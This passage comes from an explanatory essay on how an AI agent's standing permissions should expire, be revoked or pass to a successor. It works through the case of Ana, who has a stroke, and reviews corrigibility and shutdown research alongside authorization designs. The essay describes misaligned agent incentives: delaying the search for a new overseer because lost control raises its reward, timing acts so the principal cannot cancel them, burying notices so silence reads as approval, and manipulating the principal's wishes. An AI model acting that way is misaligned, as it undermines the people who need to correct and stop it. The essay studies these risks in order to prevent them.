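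That conclusion allows the gambler's arrangement if his agent unlocks the savings on Monday, since he loses only two days. An instruction to ignore him forever would take away his ability to correct the agent. The essay leaves open whether a corrigible agent could follow such a command.

The conclusion implies that obeying Ana and staying open to her correction were never separate duties for her agent. The agent could safely follow a three-year-old instruction in March because she could have changed it that afternoon. In May the instruction is the same, but the agent has lost that safeguard because she can no longer change it. The agent also can't rely on a written instruction to settle a question its author didn't foresee, such as whether to keep buying paper for an idle firm.

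The agent's first task in April should therefore be to find someone else who can correct it. This follows from the 2015 condition about repairing safety measures, if a principal who can't respond counts as a broken safety measure. Meanwhile, the agent should continue only the tasks that would do more harm if stopped than if continued, which for Ana means paying her brother's fees. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) allows a lower standard of authorization in an emergency if the record states what the decision-maker relaxed, why, and until when. The agent could make a similar record of the May payment and ask the attorney to approve the payment afterwards.

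*why should corrigible agents favor the present* also objects to the silence calculation. An agent that assumes its principal still endorses a command because she hasn't repealed it is guessing what she wants, and such guesses lead back to fully updated deference. This is a good reason never to use the calculation to override an actual order. If Ana or her attorney says stop, the agent should stop, even if it is 95% sure that Ana approved. But when nobody can give an order, the agent has to guess, since both paying and stopping depend on some view of what Ana would accept.

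Harms also asks whether an agent should give any weight to a command it expects to receive in the future. In March, Ana's agent could have predicted that she would soon cancel the paper order, but it would have been wrong to cancel it for her while it could still ask. After her stroke, that command will probably never come, and waiting for it would amount to ignoring what she had planned. Given its prediction, the agent should at least raise the matter with her successor before January.

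### Why the agent should not gain from lost control

Suppose developers reward an agent with one point for every batch of recordings it delivers, and Ana would cancel 30% of batches if she could. A planned batch is worth 0.7 points on average when she can cancel it and 1 point when she can't, so her stroke raised the agent's expected reward by 0.3 points a batch. This gives the agent a reason to delay finding her attorney. Even before April, it would have earned more by scheduling deliveries for when she was on a plane and couldn't cancel them.

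*The Veto Variable* argues that human override hinders an agent with any settled goal, but can help an agent that is uncertain about its goal. The incentive to avoid override is a serious problem for standing grants because the agent may be the first to notice that its principal has stopped responding. If telling others makes the agent worse off by its own measure, its developers are relying on it to act against its training.

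In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes removing a related incentive, the incentive to delay shutdown, by training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. An agent could prefer one year-long run to another, but it would have no preference between a one-year run and a two-year run. Thornley proves that, under some other conditions, such an agent ignores the probabilities of different run lengths when it chooses what to do, so it has no reason to give anything up to delay its own shutdown.

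*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that this can reduce performance, and that an agent may treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if it were certain. Its method scores each action by how well it would have served the original goal if the agent had rejected all updates. Under that rule, a planned batch would earn Ana's agent 1 point whether or not she could cancel it, so the agent would gain nothing from her stroke. In tests on simple navigation puzzles and on language models writing code, systems trained this way accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when no update came. These results are encouraging, but the tests were much simpler than handling someone's correspondence and bills for a year.

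Removing the gain isn't sufficient, because an agent that is indifferent to losing its principal has no reason to look for a replacement. Carey asks for a small positive incentive to keep the shutdown module in place. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) goes further by ranking several goals, with deferring to people and preserving their access to the switch above the task. It also proves a bound on the chance of a violation if the system has learned those goals with only a small error. The proofs assume a human who can use the switch, though, so Ana's agent would first have to find such a person.

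An agent that contacts Ana's attorney makes it more likely that somebody will stop it. This might seem to violate one of Thornley's conditions, that an agent must not try to cause its own shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* drops that condition because an agent should be free to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Ana's case is far less dramatic, but the agent should have the same freedom, and it would only be letting the attorney choose whether to stop it.

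### Wishes that the agent can influence

In all these models, the agent's task is to discover or obey the principal's wishes, but an agent that deals with someone every day can also change those wishes. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* models this as a decision process in which the human's reward function can change over time, partly because of what the AI does. The same event can then be good by the person's earlier standards and bad by her later ones, and the AI may be able to choose which standards she ends up with.

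Suppose that in the autumn Ana's agent plays her the audiobook every morning, and she comes to love it and asks for the studio to have all her recordings. An agent that aimed to satisfy her final wishes would have a reason to manipulate her into agreeing in this way. One that aimed to satisfy her March wishes might try to keep her from discovering the audiobook, which she might enjoy, so that she never changed her mind.

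The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either permit undesirable influence or make an AI too cautious to be practical. An AI that avoided every action that might affect Ana's wishes could hardly talk to her. So her attorney can't assume the agent used the right definition, and should ask how she came to hear the audiobook so often.

An agent can also affect how much Ana's silence reveals without changing anyone's mind. It could report a payment in the ninth paragraph of a weekly summary, or send a notice at 3 a.m. with an hour to object. Ana would be less likely to cancel, so q would fall, and an agent that kept using the old value would count her silence as approval. Someone other than the agent should therefore decide when and how it notifies her, and occasionally test whether she notices.

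## Technical designs for expiry, revocation and succession

An order to stop an AI agent works only if someone can give it and the software that would act receives it. Ana can't give the order after April. Her attorney might, but the agent could be offline or could already have passed the recordings to another program to upload. Engineers therefore use other safeguards alongside revocation. They can make permissions expire unless someone renews them, and they can make the receiving service check the authority just before it acts.

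### Permissions that end unless someone renews them

Gray and Cheriton (1989) solved an early version of this problem for networked computers in *Leases*. A central server stored the files, and each user's computer kept copies of the ones it used most. Before changing a file, the server needed approval from every computer with a copy, because otherwise some would keep using the old version. A crashed computer could not respond, so the server might wait forever.

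A lease gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. For example, a computer can rely on its copy of a file for ten seconds, and then has to renew the lease. If the server can't reach the computer, it waits for the lease to run out and changes the file anyway. As long as the computers' clocks roughly agree, a lost message can only delay the change by a few seconds.

Shorter leases mean shorter waits but more renewals. Gray and Cheriton used one system's records to estimate the effect on network traffic for files that only one computer used. Ten-second leases would cut the checking messages to a tenth of the number sent if the computer checked every time. Total traffic would be only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

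An AI agent's 30-day permission ends within 30 days even if the agent never receives a revocation, and the person who granted it could still cancel it sooner. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes recording each permission's expiry date and the longest acceptable delay before a revocation takes effect. It also proposes that a sub-agent's permission can't outlast the one it came from. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) has the same rule, and proposes replacing any long-lived permission with a series of short ones and logging each renewal.

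Website certificates are also getting shorter lives. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a site, and browsers use it to detect impostors. If a thief steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but this only works if the revocation reaches the browser. Many browsers accepted a certificate when they couldn't reach the revocation service, so a thief who blocked the check could keep using the key. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. The limit has been 200 days since March 2026. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, offers certificates that last about six days.

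This is practical for website owners because software renews their certificates, and the issuer regularly rechecks the fact each certificate depends on, which is that the applicant still controls the site's address. Ana's permissions depend on her wishes, which software can't recheck in this way, so Ana or somebody entitled to decide for her has to be involved in renewing them.

### Checking authority at the moment of action

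A permission that hasn't expired can still be the wrong one for a particular act. Santos-Grueiro, who found in experiments that few agents checked their authority unprompted, wants the service that carries out the act to check it. Under this design, called commit-time authorization, the paper merchant's computers would record Ana's order only if one complete justification held at that moment. A justification can have five parts, of which the approval and the exact match are always required.

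| Part | What must be true | Ana's paper order |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Someone entitled to approve the act has done so and has not withdrawn the approval | Her standing order for paper is still in force |
| Facts | The facts behind the approval are still true | The price is under £20,000 and the firm is open |
| Dependencies | Any earlier steps are complete | The firm has finished counting its stock |
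| Exact match | The act is the one the approval covers | The merchant, quantity and price all match |
| Path | The agent may still use this route | The firm has not closed its ordering account |

An agent needs a single approval that is both still in force and given for the current version of the item it will change. Suppose a support ticket is at version 7 when its owner gives approval 3, which lets an agent change it. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The owner gives approval 4 for the new version but later withdraws it. Neither approval now lets the agent change the ticket, because approval 3 is still in force but was given for version 7, and approval 4 was given for version 8 but has been withdrawn.

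A service might wrongly allow a change to version 8 because approval 3 is live and approval 4 matches the current version. The owner has no live approval for that change, since the same approval must pass every check. Santos-Grueiro prevents this error by requiring every signed piece of evidence to name the approval it belongs to. The change can still go ahead if another approval passes every check by itself.

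A similar mistake could happen if Ana's brother moves. Her approval to pay his old home might still be in force, and she might have approved paying the new home but later withdrawn that approval. Neither approval would justify paying the new home.

Often one organisation holds the approval and another, such as a merchant, carries out the act. The approval service then issues a reservation that works once, for that exact act, and soon expires. The merchant uses up the reservation in the same step that records the order. Because a revocation could arrive just after the approval service issues the reservation, the short expiry limits how long the merchant could still act on it.

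The design is fast enough to use. Santos-Grueiro's version added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. In tests with the LangChain toolkit, it refused 28 changes that the ordinary software made without authority.

Its main weakness is that the service checks only the facts somebody has listed. The care-home payment in May would pass every check unless somebody had listed "the owner can still object", in which case it would fail. A service that checks one act at a time can also miss when several acts together exceed a limit. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* names the lack of limits on combined actions as one of the main gaps in current systems. For example, two sub-agents that could each spend £500 might both pay the care home. *The Agent Operating System* would prevent this by making sub-agents share one budget and updating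 it in a single step.

### What a revocation has to reach

By the time Ana's attorney revokes a permission, the agent may have given a credential to a sub-agent, queued an upload or set a timer for January. A saved copy of data can also remain after the permission to read the original ends, as Zhou and Zhang point out.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how a task can look finished when it isn't. An agent puts a message in a queue and makes a reservation with a supplier. The owner's system then cancels the task, revokes the token and confirms that the program has exited. All of this succeeds, but the message is still in the queue, where another program can pick it up and turn the reservation into an order.

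Deleting every program that touched the task would prevent the order, but some of those programs may also be working for other people. Zhu and Wang instead retire one source of authority in four steps:

1. The system records that the old authorization has ended and issues no new permissions under it.
2. Each service that could carry out an act starts refusing requests that depend on the old authorization.
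3. The services account for everything already under way, including messages travelling between them.
4. Shared work continues only if another current authorization is enough to support it alone.

Messages in transit need separate attention because two services can both correctly report an empty queue while a message is travelling between them. There are three possible final verdicts: the old authorization can't cause anything new, it still can, or nobody can tell. A timeout never counts as success. In Zhu and Wang's small set of tests, a late act got through after a plain cancellation and when the system took step 1 without step 2, but the services rejected it when the system took both steps.

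A service may report that it has applied a revocation while operations it approved earlier are still in progress. In *When Does Authorization End?*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested this on Kafka, software that companies use to pass messages between programs. Every server had applied the revocation, but a write that had already passed its permission check still went through. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by making the revocation wait for such writes to finish before reporting success.

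GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code, had a different fault in its tool for AI agents. An application could approve one version of some code and ask the tool to merge it, but could not specify the version. Even if the application checked the code right before the merge, someone could change it after the check. GitHub's ordinary interface avoids this by letting the caller name the approved version and refusing to merge any other.

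Santos-Grueiro concludes that an authorization has ended only when nobody can issue new permissions under it and no earlier permission can still cause an act its owner would reject. Harmless work can continue, so Ana's attorney wouldn't need to shut down every program the agent had started, only those that could still send recordings. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases for variety, so they don't show how common such gaps are, but they suggest that the attorney should ask for a list of pending work as well as confirmation that the permission is gone.

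### When the agent itself has changed

Sometimes an agent changes while its permission stays the same. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* proposes that each grant should set a ceiling on what the agent may do and list the kinds of change to the agent that leave the grant valid. If B is the ceiling and P is the authority the agent proposes to use, the agent gets only P ∩ B, the part of P within B. The system might let an agent with a good record use more of B, but only the user can raise B.

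The list of changes applies separately. Ana might accept routine updates but not a switch to another company's model. Such a switch would suspend the grant, even for the usual £500 payment. New tools, sub-agents and memories can matter as much as a new model, and so can a new phase of the work, such as moving from drafting a message to sending it.

Suspension is sensible while Ana can review and approve the new version. But if her provider replaced the model in June, nobody could approve it, and the update would cut off her brother's payments. The list needs to allow routine replacements for that task or name someone else who can approve them.

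*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) deals with agents that developers replace, copy or roll back to an earlier state. Restoring a February backup could bring back a permission that the principal withdrew in March. Services should therefore keep revocation records where the agent can't roll them back or overwrite them.

### Five states of a principal

None of these designs would respond to Ana's stroke unless some part of the system recorded it. Bucci and colleagues want authorization systems to track whether the principal can still direct, correct and stop the agent. Their draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation sets out five states.

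| State | Signs | What the agent may do | Who or what guides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reachable, coherent and behaving as usual | Follow current instructions and accept new ones | Her current wishes |
| Temporarily unavailable | Asleep, travelling or briefly out of reach | Carry on within existing permissions and wait for her | Her earlier wishes |
| Impaired | Present, but responding less or differently from usual | Only what she approved in advance for this state, holding any new instructions until she recovers | Her earlier wishes, within narrower limits |
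| Unresponsive | A long silence, for a medical or unknown reason | Hand over to the person she designated and record the handover | That person, following the wishes she expressed earlier |
| Permanently incapacitated | A formal assessment by a qualified person | Act under a durable power of attorney or similar document, tracing every act to the original grant | The designated person, following her earlier wishes |

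Ana's state is normal in March and unresponsive in April. It becomes permanent incapacity only if an assessor says so. If she recovers some speech in the autumn, she probably counts as impaired. The states apply to everyone in a chain of authority, so if her bookkeeper had authorized the agent, his illness would matter too. People can also gain capacity, as when a child grows old enough to take over decisions from a parent.

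The rule for impairment seems too strict. It would protect Ana from a confused request to empty her account, or from a swindler who had talked her into making one. But English law presumes that an adult has capacity, and Ana might still be able to cancel a magazine. The rule also treats "stop" like any other new instruction. It would be better for the agent to hold requests that spend money or disclose information, but to pause the recordings if Ana asked and tell her attorney. Pausing the care-home payments would hurt her brother, so the attorney should confirm that first.

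### Who decides which state applies

Bucci and colleagues leave open who has the authority to decide that Ana is impaired or unresponsive. They want systems to infer her condition from her presence, how quickly she responds and how she usually behaves. They mention working implementations that produce such a signal in real time, but give no error rates to show how accurate it is.

Even a good detector of incapacity would raise mostly false alarms, because few people lose capacity in any given month. Suppose a provider monitors 100,000 users and 50 of them lose capacity in a month. A detector that caught 90% of those 50 and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would find 45 real cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Many of the people it flagged would be on holiday, depressed, newly divorced or using a different phone. It could also miss a real case if a relative kept answering the user's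 messages.

A false alarm matters more under this draft because a change to "unresponsive" transfers authority without a person deciding at the time. Somebody who wanted control of Ana's money could hide her phone and wait. Continuous monitoring also seriously intrudes on everyone who stays well.

An alarm should therefore start an enquiry. The agent could try to reach Ana another way, then call someone she had named. In the meantime it could pause the paper order, which would do little harm if the alarm is false. Giving a cousin control of her bank account needs much stronger evidence, such as a doctor's assessment together with a valid power of attorney, or a court order. The agent shouldn't make the final judgment itself, especially if it would gain from working without supervision.

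### Keeping the care-home payments going

Suppose Ana had to renew every permission each quarter and last did so in mid-February. Her brother's payments would stop in mid-May, about a month after her stroke, when she could do nothing about it. An expiry date calculated only from how quickly people's wishes change would not account for this problem.

Bucci and Lu want services to refuse any act whose authority they can't confirm, even during a network outage. Bucci and colleagues allow exceptions where refusing would do more harm than continuing, if someone designs and justifies each one in advance. The care-home payments are a good candidate for such an exception, and there are at least three ways to build it.

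| Design | Care-home payments | Recordings and paper | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A successor renews | Continue if the successor confirms in time | The successor decides | Nobody may be entitled to act for months |
| The grant narrows to essential acts | Continue up to a fixed limit | Stop | Somebody has to define "essential" beforehand |
| Ana leaves an instruction for incapacity | Follow what she wrote | Follow what she wrote | She may never write it, or it may become outdated |

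A successor who renews the authorization can notice that the brother has moved or that the fees have risen. To guard against one dishonest or mistaken person, Ana could require two of three friends to agree. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes this kind of group approval as a type of delegation. If each friend had an independent 80% chance of being reachable in a given week, at least two would be reachable about 90% of the time. If she had named only two friends and needed both, they would both be reachable 64% of the time. However, unless the friends have a durable power of attorney or some other legal authority, Ana's bank may be right to refuse the payment.

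Narrowing the agent's authority to essential payments works even if nobody answers. A payment could qualify as essential if stopping it would hurt someone, the recipient is fixed and the amount is small. Six more months of Ana's payments would cost £3,000 at most, a modest risk compared with her brother losing his home. But a provider that defined "essential" for all its customers might protect rent but leave out fees for a relative's care.

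A written instruction fits Ana's wishes best, because she could say that her brother's fees matter more than her contract with the studio. It might read: "If I miss a renewal, pay my brother's care home up to £550 a month for six months, send no recordings, buy no paper, and contact my cousin and my solicitor." Like any standing grant, it can become outdated, so she should review it while she is well. It also can't extend legal authority that would otherwise end, which is another reason to sign a durable power of attorney.

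The three designs work best together. Ana's instruction or the provider's default would cover the first few months, and then her successor would take over. The agent should warn Ana and her contacts well before a permission expires. If it sent the warning in mid-April and got no reply, her contacts would have a month to find out why. When the six months end, it should warn them again instead of silently stopping the payments.

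### Approval fatigue

Users who are asked to renew permissions too often may stop reviewing the requests. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues' *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* describes a suspicious user who at first gives an agent very few permissions. The agent keeps asking for more, and the user almost always agrees. The user starts clicking "OK" without thinking, then grants broad permissions to end the interruptions, and eventually finds the bank account empty.

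If Ana had 40 permissions and renewed each one monthly, she would get 480 renewal requests a year. If she renewed the five riskiest every quarter and the others once a year, she would get 55, and could deal with many of them in one sitting. Bucci and colleagues similarly recommend matching the amount of checking to the consequences of the act. Broader permissions would also reduce the number of requests, but they would let the agent do things Ana never considered.

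Fatigue also makes a renewal weaker evidence of what she wants. If she approves every request within two seconds, she may have approved the one in February without considering whether she still wanted the paper. A useful request would remind her what the permission is for, how often the agent has used it, and what will happen if she doesn't answer.

### Payment mandates and the EU rule on stopping smart contracts

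Payment systems for AI agents already use expiry dates. In the September 2025 version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, a user who won't be present for a purchase signs an "intent mandate" that describes what the agent may buy and when the permission ends. The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the same month, gives a merchant a payment token for one checkout, with a maximum amount and an expiry time.

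These limits suit shopping better than supporting a relative for years. A mandate that ran until the end of January would stop Ana's agent from ordering paper in February, but the agent couldn't tell from it that her firm had closed at Christmas. To support her brother, she would need a very long mandate or regular renewals. Neither of these early specifications provided for a successor to renew a mandate after its author lost capacity.

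Article 36 of the European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires certain smart contracts to include a way to terminate or interrupt them safely. It also requires access controls and records of the code and transactions, among other things. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the article applies to those who sell applications that use smart contracts, or deploy smart contracts for others, to carry out data-sharing agreements. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, would remove all of these requirements.

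As of early December 2026, the removal is still a proposal. EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which the two sides still have to agree on a text.

Keeping Article 36 would do little for Ana's brother, since a program that pays his care home isn't carrying out a data-sharing agreement. A stop button helps only if somebody is entitled to press it and can tell when they should. When someone depends on the payments, the person with the button also needs a way to change the amount or the recipient, because stopping the program would leave the fees unpaid.
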